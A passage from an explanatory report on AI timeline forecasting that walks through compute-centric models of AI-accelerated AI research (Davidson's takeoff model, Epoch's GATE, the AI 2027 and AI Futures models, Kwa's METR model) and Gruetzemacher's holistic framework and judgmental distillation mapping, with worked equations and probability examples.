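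Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and a later one from Epoch, called GATE, both kept her method of estimating how much computing power is needed, but added the effect of AI speeding up the research that lowers that amount. Crox found that putting Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model moved its date for AGI to 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models centered on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions as severely as researchers test those of climate and economic models, and to keep comparing the forecasts with events.

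## Modeling AI that speeds up AI research

The earlier compute-based forecasts mostly take the growth of effective compute as given. But AI now does part of the research behind that growth, so later modelers have tried to include a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Two things slow this loop. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers, human or artificial, doesn't add computing power.

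### A minimal growth equation

Most of these models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth driven by research. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of effective compute that each actual operation is worth. In the notation of Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026),

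dS/dt = L^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is research labor, C is computing power, and α and ζ describe how much research output rises with each. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

g = L^α × C^ζ / S^β

If β is zero, a constant research effort improves software by a constant percentage each year. If β is positive, the same effort brings shrinking percentage gains, and growth stays steady only if labor or compute keeps rising.

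Now suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so L rises in proportion to S. The growth rate becomes

g = constant × S^(α − β)

Growth accelerates if α is greater than β and slows if α is smaller, because each doubling of S takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and with the values swapped, each takes 15% more. In the accelerating case, S would become infinite on a definite date, so physical limits or other factors missing from the equation must eventually stop the acceleration.

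The accelerating case is often called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assesses whether one will happen by comparing the pace of software progress in several fields with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what would follow full automation if compute stayed constant, and estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of progress would occur in under one year.

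Progress can speed up a great deal even if α is smaller than β, because companies keep adding chips. Kwa assumes that human research labor doubles each year and compute grows 2.6-fold. Under those assumptions, with α = 0.3, ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.6, which lie within his ranges, software efficiency would eventually grow about 3.7-fold a year with human researchers. With AI researchers, whose numbers rise with both chips and software, it would eventually grow about 18-fold a year, which is slightly more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The feedback loop would still fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

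### Faster researchers and faster progress

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up AI progress by much less than 1.7 times. Suppose labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that α and ζ are both one half. The extra labor then multiplies the output of software research by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3. If software and larger training runs each supply half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress becomes about 1.15 times as fast. This gain shrinks over time because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

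Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, estimating the labor uplift needed for a given speed-up in overall progress. For software alone to double the pace of AI progress, software research must go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, then squares it to get a labor uplift of 4x to 9x. Sustaining the faster pace for several months requires still more labor, perhaps 10x, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12x from the company's internal models.

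These estimates refer to an increase in researchers' speed, not their number. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they have to coordinate and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, having 100 times as many coders working in parallel is worth about as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast.

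The relation between labor and progress is disputed. Anthropic's employees put their productivity uplift at 4x, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that researchers working 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. Under the square-root rule, if software and training compute contribute equally to progress, a 40x uplift would make progress 3.7 times as fast. Getting only 2x would require an exponent on labor of about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

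A power formula also has no ceiling, so enough labor could make up for any shortage of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula that does have one:

Y = [½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and a negative ρ means neither input can fully replace the other. In the table, K is fixed at 1 and ρ is −0.2.

| Research labor | Pace with the square-root rule | Pace with a compute ceiling |
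|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x |
| 100x | 10x | 6x |
| 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 24x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32x |

The two formulas give nearly the same result at a 10x uplift, so it is hard to tell from today's measurements which one will hold once AI does all the research.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the feedback loop into Cotra's biological anchors framework. He introduced his draft report in January 2023 with the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The report estimates the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

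The model requires estimates of how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can "readily" do 100% of cognitive tasks, and how much less is enough for 20%. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if organizations could profitably fit it into their work within a year. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

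At each step of the simulation, the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. AI then adds to human labor in producing goods and services, which attracts more investment, and in designing better chips and algorithms. All of these enlarge the next training run.

With Davidson's preferred settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports that randomly varying the inputs gave a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years if AGI arrives before 2100.

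The gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% largely determines the length of takeoff. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, closing it at the 12-fold yearly growth of the earlier crossing example would take 3.7 years without further help from AI. If AI doubled the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, it would take less than two years. For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap also makes AGI arrive sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer, because useful AI appears earlier and has more time to speed up research.

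Davidson paid little attention to the cost of running AI. An A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, so hardware matching the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ would cost about $10 an hour. Physical equipment is a much tighter limit in his model. With equipment and technology fixed, even infinite cognitive labor would raise economic output only about fourfold, so AGI can arrive before transformative AI.

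The main weakness is the 20% starting point. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that nobody can straightforwardly measure what share of all cognitive tasks AI can do. Without that measurement, a forecaster can't tell whether takeoff has begun and can only guess the size of the remaining gap.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) has a similar automation curve but models investment in much more detail. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. Users set values for the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production and how easily one kind of work can replace another.

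An AI development module turns spending into effective compute. The money can go toward buying chips, improving future chips or improving software. Software improvements apply to every chip already in use, but hardware improvements apply only to new ones. Rapid expansion raises the price of each additional chip, and the stock of chips loses about 30% of its capacity a year.

An automation module then converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI does. This share starts rising at T / 10^Δ, where T is the effective compute needed for full automation. Between these points, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. For example, if T is 10³⁴, Δ is 5, and AI already does 10% of tasks (all invented values), automation starts rising at 10²⁹. Each tenfold increase then adds 18 points, so AI does 46% of tasks at 10³¹. Using more compute to run the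 AI can substitute for some training, but only within a few orders of magnitude.

Finally, a macroeconomic module calculates output from human workers, AI workers and equipment. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximize households' benefit over time. More automation raises output and the return on further AI, so the planner invests more. The results include yearly world output, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. The AI Futures Project reports that the model gives AGI in 2034 with the median parameters.

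In *GATE*, AI progress feeds back into research through research spending. The equation for software progress resembles the minimal one above, but spending replaces labor and compute. *GATE* suggests lowering the returns to spending if human researchers remain a bottleneck. It does not separately model AI replacing those researchers, so it is of little use for analyzing a company whose researchers suddenly become much faster while its budget stays the same.

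The model also makes strong assumptions about its planner. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation takes and counts all of society's gains from research, including those a company could never collect. Both assumptions tend to make the model's investment too high. Optional settings weaken them, but even the setting that lets the planner doubt whether full automation is possible assumes that it is. The model is therefore better for comparing the economic effects of different assumptions than for finding out whether AGI is near.

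### The *AI 2027* timelines model and its critic

*AI 2027* replaced brain comparisons with benchmark trends. The simpler version of its April 2025 model extended METR's time horizon to the estimated length a superhuman coder would need. Each doubling could take as long as the last or less, and AI assistance sped up the whole process. Another version started from the date when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for AI to handle features of real engineering that those tasks lack, such as large codebases and slow feedback.

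In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the code and the mathematics. The main target was the faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for n doublings is

10 × d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10 × d, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches any target within a few years from almost any starting point. In the earlier example with a four-month first doubling, an AI with a 3-hour horizon reached 2,000 hours in 25 months. An AI with a horizon a thousand times shorter, about 11 seconds, would take 35 months, and one with a one-nanosecond horizon would take just under 40. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed doubling times and very little on the AI's present ability.

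titotal also objected that the forecasters had too few data points to distinguish their curve from many others, and that their curve fitted the history of the time horizon poorly when extended backward. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He did not accept that the critique overturned the main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and he challenged others to build a better model. The two also defended the curve with the argument, described earlier, that the horizon must eventually become infinite.

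That argument supports an upward bend at some point, but not a 10% reduction starting now. Lifland had partly allowed for such errors. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its successor in December 2025. The AI Futures Model covers the whole period from today's coding assistants to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI about twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. It has 33 parameters, some from data and the rest from intuition. The same loop runs throughout:

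1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. The company assigns people and AI to the tasks. Work left undone on one task holds up the others, so automating half of them helps only moderately.
3. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste determines how much it gains from each experiment.
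5. The resulting research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns.
6. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

**Automating coding.** The forecaster first sets the Automated Coder threshold, which is the amount of effective compute needed to reach an Automated Coder. In the December version, the forecaster chose the time horizon such an AI would need, then extended METR's trend to find the effective compute corresponding to that horizon. The simulated company reaches the threshold sooner if AI speeds up research and later if chip supply, investment or hiring slows. Since August 2026, forecasters have also been able to set the threshold from coding uplift or from AI companies' revenue.

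**Automating research taste.** The next milestone after automated coding is the Superhuman AI Researcher. The model initially assumed that a researcher with taste at about the top one-in-a-thousand level gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. In the model, AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so its taste matters little until it is better than that of most of the staff. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the company.

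**After full automation.** Once AI does all the research, improvements in coding matter less and less because the company still has limited compute for experiments. Very fast growth then usually requires what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research speed-up quicker than the last. This condition resembles the comparison of α with β above. In Lifland's median case, ideas get harder to find slightly faster than taste improves, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence as compute grows, but more slowly.

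The forecaster gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. The computer draws one value for each parameter, runs the simulation, and records when each milestone arrives. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of dates. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the Automated Coder by the end of 2029, the model gives a 30% chance of reaching it by then. Some draws are correlated, so runs with rapid progress in coding tend to have rapid progress in taste.

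This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs affects the forecast, but it cannot correct a badly chosen range or account for something the model leaves out. Lifland therefore set his own median at mid-2032, later than the simulations' median of late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

### Why the new dates were later

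With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model's forecast was December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference of about five years between the January 2027 and December 2031 forecasts as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
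|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item came from diminishing returns, which the old model had not handled properly. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software progress would stay twice as fast forever. In the minimal equation, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate only at first. The faster S rises, the faster ideas get harder to find, so growth falls back toward its earlier rate unless effort rises again.

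The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would help before reaching the superhuman coder milestone. The project traced about half of the overestimate to a bug and the rest to an optimistic method of interpolating between the present and the milestone. It said these corrections had changed its members' views more than new evidence about AI had.

The new model did not remove the problem that titotal had found. Kwa calculated that the parameter for how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model for METR therefore leaves out time horizons and separate research taste, and has only eight parameters. It estimates how fast AI takes over research tasks as effective compute grows, and assumes that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, labor speeds up by a factor of

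1 / (1 − f)

This gives 2x at 50% automation, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%. Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. Two quite different model structures thus gave dates in the early 2030s, but these dates are not independent evidence, because Kwa took many of his parameter values from other timeline models, which he called "basically educated guesses".

### Adding training runs

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model let a company use a better algorithm as soon as its researchers found it. In reality, many improvements help only after the company trains a new AI. The August version simulates the leading AI's training run, so the AI doing the research at any moment has only the improvements that were available when the company trained it.

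The delay matters most when progress is fast. If software efficiency doubles every year, a model trained with three-month-old methods is about 16% behind one trained with the latest methods. If it doubles every month, the same model is behind by a factor of eight. A fixed delay would also remove the infinite growth from the minimal equation, because the last completed model limits research labor until the next one is ready. Growth could still accelerate from one model to the next.

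The change lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. It also lets forecasters model what would happen if a government or a group of companies limited the compute available for training. Because the project discovered the omission late, it suspected that other delays might still be missing.

### What evidence could distinguish the settings

Past growth data can't determine the most important parameters, because research labor and computing power rose together. The two hypothetical settings below both fit a history in which, each year, human research labor doubles, compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency grows 3.7-fold.

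| | Compute matters more | Labor matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on labor (α) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Exponent on compute (ζ) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Difficulty of new ideas (β) | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Each software doubling after full automation, with fixed chips | 23% longer than the last | 4% shorter than the last |

To distinguish them, forecasters need a period in which labor rises much faster than compute, and Anthropic may have had one. METR estimated in its November 2026 assessment that AI progress at the company had become about twice as fast and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the probability of reaching that pace by that month had been less than 4%.

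Based on this, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks better AI adds research labor faster than he had assumed, because labor appears to have risen much more than he expected for the improvement in AI's capability scores. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps but doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, which may mean that a given research effort produces more progress than he had thought. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but far from certain.

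More direct measurements would help. Kwa proposes repeating uplift experiments over several years, testing older models on the work people now give to newer ones, and counting the research tasks that AI takes over each year. In his analysis, the date depends most on how quickly AI takes over these tasks and how hard it is to find new ideas. Testing his model on earlier years wouldn't help much, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Experiments could also compare how well people and AI choose which studies to run, since the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how fast research taste improves.

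Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they want companies to track it in standard formats. Companies hold the best data but have commercial reasons to keep it private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. Outside modelers can adjust their parameters to match METR's conclusions but can't check those conclusions against the underlying data.

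## The 2019 holistic framework and its maps of possible paths

The models in the previous section follow a single path, in which growing effective compute lets AI take over coding and then the rest of AI research. When Gruetzemacher proposed his holistic framework in 2019, that path was only one of several candidates. Human-level AI might have come from one powerful algorithm or from many components developed separately. A large set of narrow AI services might have transformed society without forming a general intelligence. Some researchers also hoped to write algorithms that would design better AI on their own.

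A survey that produces one median date combines all these routes, so its users can't tell how far to move the date when one line of research fails. Gruetzemacher wanted forecasters to map the technologies that might lead to transformative AI, with a probability curve for each. He called this method judgmental distillation mapping. The holistic framework is a repeating cycle that supplies forecasts for the map and passes the results to planners.

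### Matching methods to questions

Gruetzemacher also wanted a new approach because no single forecasting method suits every part of the problem. Extrapolation can work very well when the right data exist. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would reach the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess has one rating scale for people and machines, and Russell and Norvig had thirty years of ratings, but nobody has comparable data for general intelligence.

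Judgmental methods also have limits. Prediction markets work best for simple, short-term questions, while Delphi panels work better under high uncertainty. Gruetzemacher writes that even superforecasters predict events more than five years away no better than chance. How far ahead people can forecast also depends on the subject. For example, Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held for nearly fifty years.

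Superforecasters could therefore give a sensible probability for a benchmark result two years away. They would have much more trouble forecasting a machine that depends on several inventions nobody has made yet. Gruetzemacher's solution was to use such methods only for the nearest technologies and to estimate later dates from how the technologies depend on one another.

### The failed roadmap of 2009

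Companies already used technology roadmaps to plan a series of inventions. Chip makers had great success with them, and even wrote Moore's law into their industry's official roadmap. They all agreed on what made a chip better, and each generation of chips resembled the last.

In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes why the meeting disappointed its organizers. All the participants specialized in human-level AI, and most favored a roadmap that suited their own research, so they could not agree on a path. The organizers concluded that the task was like climbing a mountain with many routes, where nobody can tell from the bottom which is easiest.

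The workshop produced a grid of seven milestones, arranged by how much individual ability and how much social and cultural engagement each required. They ranged from playing unfamiliar video games, through reading comprehension and school learning, to a test in which the machine must hold ordinary human jobs. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought one could argue that AI had completed up to half of them by 2019. But the grid had no arrows between milestones, so it didn't show whether success at video games was progress toward passing the employment test.

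Two later proposals went into more technical detail. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described a simulated "kindergarten" in which a scripted teacher would reward a machine for learning to communicate, but they had no concrete plan for harder parts such as long-term memory. Brenden Lake and colleagues listed ingredients of human-like intelligence, including an intuitive grasp of physics and the ability to learn how to learn. Neither group diagrammed how the parts depended on one another. Today's leading systems get most of their knowledge from existing text, not from a scripted teacher, so a map of several possible routes would have been safer than any one plan.

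### Scenario network mapping

Gruetzemacher grouped three existing planning techniques under the name scenario mapping. These techniques have no strict limit on the number of scenarios and connect them in a directed graph, a network in which arrows show which development leads to which. In traditional scenario planning, a group usually writes two to eight scenarios, each a complete story about the future. On a scenario map, each scenario is a small part of a story, such as one new technology, and a path through the network joins the parts into a whole story.

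Gruetzemacher thought scenario network mapping, which Dennis List introduced in 2005, was the best technique for finding the pieces. Participants in a typical workshop generate several hundred possibilities and reduce them to between 30 and 50. They draw an event tree for each one, with the developments that could lead to it as roots and its possible consequences as branches, and then join the trees. They can also break any item into smaller ones. For instance, if "long-term memory" is too vague to connect to anything, they can replace it with separate items for storing and retrieving information.

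*Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) adapted the technique for AI researchers. It recommended 15 to 20 experts and four sessions totaling about 16 hours, which could fit into two days.

1. Groups list recent milestones in the main branches of AI, vote for the most important ones with stickers, and draw their event trees.
2. The participants propose different visions of how AGI might arrive. One group then works forward from current technologies while another works backward from the visions.
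3. The facilitator joins the trees with ribbon. Everyone votes on what to keep, and small groups fill the gaps between the forward and backward work.
4. The participants settle the final links and add a second layer to the map, made up of milestones that would show progress along each path.

Working from both ends shows where nobody can explain how today's technology would lead to the supposed next step. The method also avoids the quarrel of 2009, because rival researchers can each put their own route on the map. Routes are still kept or dropped by vote, however, so one with a single well-informed supporter could disappear along with the bad ideas. The finished map is also qualitative, with no probabilities or dates.

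### Cognitive maps and fuzzy cognitive maps

The political scientist Robert Axelrod began using cognitive maps in the 1970s to diagram people's beliefs about cause and effect. Each point is a concept, such as "investment in AI", and each arrow is a belief that one concept affects another, such as investment leading to larger training runs. An interviewer can draw one map per expert, which makes it easier to see where two experts disagree.

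In the 1980s Bart Kosko turned these drawings into something a computer could run. In a fuzzy cognitive map, every concept has a level between 0 and 1, and every arrow has a weight, usually between −1 and 1. A common rule for updating concept j is

new level of j = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current levels of the concepts with arrows leading to j, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of those arrows, and f is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In an invented example, investment has a level of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 on training runs, while a chip shortage has a level of 0.6 and a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.22, which the standard logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns into about 0.55. The computer repeats the calculation for all concepts until the levels settle.

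The result of 0.55 is a level of activity, not a probability, and one step of the calculation doesn't correspond to any number of months or years. Such a map can show how a chip shortage would affect everything connected to it, but a forecaster can't read a date from the map. Gruetzemacher kept the network structure and replaced the levels with probability curves over dates.

### Judgmental distillation mapping

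The method combines three kinds of material: historical data and the statistical forecasts drawn from them, expert opinions and forecasts, and scenarios. One forecaster could make a small map, but Gruetzemacher expected that a serious attempt would need a team.

1. **Gather the material.** The team collects indicators such as training compute, runs surveys and interviews, and searches publications and patents for signs of fast-growing research. Scenarios come from interviews, a mapping workshop or an earlier round.
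2. **Question the experts.** No expert can absorb everything, so the team selects material for each one and writes individual questions. The experts comment on the scenarios, adjust the statistical forecasts and explain how the technologies depend on one another.
3. **Distill the map.** The team combines the answers into a network, typically of six to twenty technologies. It can have several end points, such as human-level AI and a broad set of AI services.
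4. **Forecast the nearest technologies.** A Delphi panel, a prediction market or superforecasters can forecast these directly, as long as the result is a full probability curve.
5. **Judge the links.** Experts say which technologies a later one needs, which are alternatives, and how much the arrival of one changes the chances of another.
6. **Simulate the rest.** A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one in the AI Futures Model, draws dates for the nearest technologies and works out the later dates from the links.

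Under a simple rule for the links, a technology that needs two others can't arrive before the later of their dates. If either is enough, the earlier date is the limit. The forecaster can also add a delay for combining the parts. The table shows three invented simulation runs, without delays, for a map with two routes, one that needs both A and B and one that needs only C.

| Run | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | A and B both available | Some route open |
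|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2033 | 2041 | 2033 | 2033 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2027 | 2029 | 2045 | 2029 | 2029 |

In two of the three runs, at least one route is open by the end of 2030. The map in Gruetzemacher's paper shows what the full output might look like, but he assigned its starting dates at random and warned readers not to treat it as a forecast.

Limiting the map to twenty technologies or fewer keeps the experts' work manageable, because they have to decide whether each pair is linked. Six technologies form 15 pairs, twenty form 190 and fifty form 1,225. Many pairs will plainly have no link, but the experts still have to check them. Links between pairs may also be insufficient, since two technologies might help a third only when both are present.

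### How much the links matter

Suppose that A has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, B has a 50% chance and C has a 20% chance. If all three are independent, A and B both arrive with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The chance that at least one route is open is then

1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.20) = 44%

Now suppose that B is built on A and never arrives without it. Every future that contains B also contains A, so the chance of having both is simply the chance of B, 50%. The chance that at least one route is open becomes

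1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.20) = 60%

The separate forecasts for A, B and C haven't changed. Other assumptions about the links give other answers.

| Assumption | A and B both by 2030 | Some route open by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 30% | 44% |
| B never arrives without A, and C is independent | 50% | 60% |
| B never arrives without A, and C never arrives without both | 50% | 50% |
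| A and B coincide as rarely as possible, and C is independent | 10% | 28% |

A link between A and B raises the chance that the route needing both is open, but a link between that route and C lowers the chance that at least one route is open, because C helps only if A or B fails. If a single event, such as a collapse in research funding, could stop all three, the map contains fewer real alternatives than it seems to. If nothing is known about the links, the chance that at least one route is open could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

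A moderate error in one of the dates matters less here. If the team raises A's chance from 60% to 70% and keeps everything independent, the chance of an open route rises only from 44% to 48%. Without any links, it would reach 60% only if A were certain. A team that spends months refining the forecast for A but assumes independence for convenience should probably have spent that time estimating the links.

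Conditional questions are one way to measure a link. An expert who accepts the 60% for A might say that if A arrives by 2030, B has a 70% chance of arriving by then too. The chance that both arrive would then be 42%, and the chance that some route is open would be about 54%. Conditional questions can also reveal contradictions. If the expert answered 90% instead, the chance that both arrive would be 54%, which is impossible if B's own chance is only 50%.

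Links also affect how planners should react to news. If A arrives before 2030 and nothing else changes, the chance of an open route by 2030 rises from 44% to 60% in the independent case, and from 60% to about 87% if B depends on A, because A's arrival also makes B much more likely. If it becomes clear that A won't arrive by 2030, the chance falls to 20% in both cases.

### The full cycle

Gruetzemacher considered four inputs more or less essential for a reasonable result at a reasonable cost: technological and social indicators, searches of publications and patents, interviews, and surveys. He treated mapping workshops, Delphi panels, superforecasters and prediction markets as optional. At least one source must still supply probability curves for the nearest technologies. If the team can't afford a better method, a survey could do this by asking for the dates by which each technology has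 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

Each round produces a map with dates for planners and expert feedback for forecasters. The planners add the political, economic and social factors that the map leaves out. They can write three or four narrative scenarios for officials, build a more detailed scenario network for internal use, and test their plans in a role-playing game. None of this requires AI experts. The forecasters combine the experts' comments about gaps and badly chosen questions with new data to improve the next round. Gruetzemacher thought the forecasting half of this process would be enough to produce the map of technical possibilities that Allan Dafoe had requested in a 2018 research agenda for AI governance.

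Gruetzemacher suggested a round each year, partly to avoid wearing out the experts, but that now looks too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would come too late to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the length of task AI can complete would grow about tenfold between annual rounds. A team could update the dates of the nearest technologies every month and keep the interviews about links for the yearly round, since the links should change more slowly.

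### Brundage's earlier framework

Gruetzemacher knew of only one earlier framework for modeling or forecasting AI progress, which Miles Brundage presented at an AI conference in 2016. Brundage wanted to model progress from four elements: hardware, software, human input, and the performance of specialized AI systems. He relied on indicators and statistical forecasts. He thought forecasters needed a rigorous model of this kind before they could write plausible scenarios for planners.

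Gruetzemacher used scenarios much earlier in the process than Brundage did, as raw material for the map, and asked experts to connect the pieces. He also wanted many indicators, because he thought a few numbers could not represent a technology whose design was still unknown, while a model like Brundage's needs a manageable set of quantities that an equation can relate.

Brundage later tried to bring expert judgment and scenarios into formal models based on game theory and simulated agents. He did not produce another complete framework, but Gruetzemacher drew on the difficulties Brundage had identified.

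The best-known quantitative forecasts since then, such as the AI Futures Model, have been closer to Brundage's original plan. That model includes a small map, in which an Automated Coder comes before a Superhuman AI Researcher, but equations determine the delay between them. Rerunning the model is much easier than repeating a round of interviews. However, every simulation follows the same route, so the model can represent a breakthrough from another direction only by widening the range of some parameter.

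### What Gruetzemacher carried out

Gruetzemacher tried many of the components in his doctoral research at Auburn University. His dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), covers a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications, a Delphi study and two new mapping methods. Two of the techniques produced forecasts. He said he knew of no earlier demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any field.

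The **survey** was the 2018 conference survey with five levels of automation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do at fixed dates. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. Nobody can score the 2023 answer without an agreed way to measure that share. The research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and others recommends surveys more for short- and medium-term forecasts, and for finding out which areas AI will affect, than for distant timelines.

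**Interviews.** Gruetzemacher interviewed experts about the survey questions while the survey was running. Machine-learning experts had helped him refine the wording of those questions. He reported that talking to leading specialists in particular branches of AI gave him significant insights into future progress.

**Publication analysis.** In the framework paper, Gruetzemacher expected the mapping of publications and citations to play a "huge role" in any AI forecasting framework. He was less sure which results would help experts during distillation, because different software packages produce different maps of the same field. An interactive map might help the experts more than a printed one.

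Gruetzemacher and his coauthors used the Delphi technique to find out which questions forecasters should study, not to forecast dates. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. In the first round the experts proposed questions and methods, and in the second they rated the proposals from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The team judged the technique effective at identifying and ranking important questions, although many experts left some ratings blank.

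| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Methods that combine statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

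The ratings partly support Gruetzemacher's approach. Combined methods scored highest of any method for importance, but the experts rated finding plausible paths, the main purpose of his maps, among the less feasible tasks. Small differences between scores mean little, because only five to nine people rated each of these items and forecasting practitioners seem to have been overrepresented compared with researchers.

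Gruetzemacher and Paradice tested the AGI version of scenario network mapping in one workshop with early-career researchers and used the experience to refine the procedure. They recommended more trials and called on established AGI researchers to hold a full workshop. The dissertation presents both of its new mapping methods as developed and demonstrated.

A month later, the agenda described the same techniques as not yet demonstrated in practice. Both statements can be true if the dissertation showed that people can carry out the steps, but nobody had yet used them for real forecasting and checked the results. The agenda invites others to create variations on the framework. It names one other approach that meets the criteria for a holistic framework, a cyclical forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, described in 2017. The journal version of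 the agenda came out in September 2021.

### Cost and dependence on judgment

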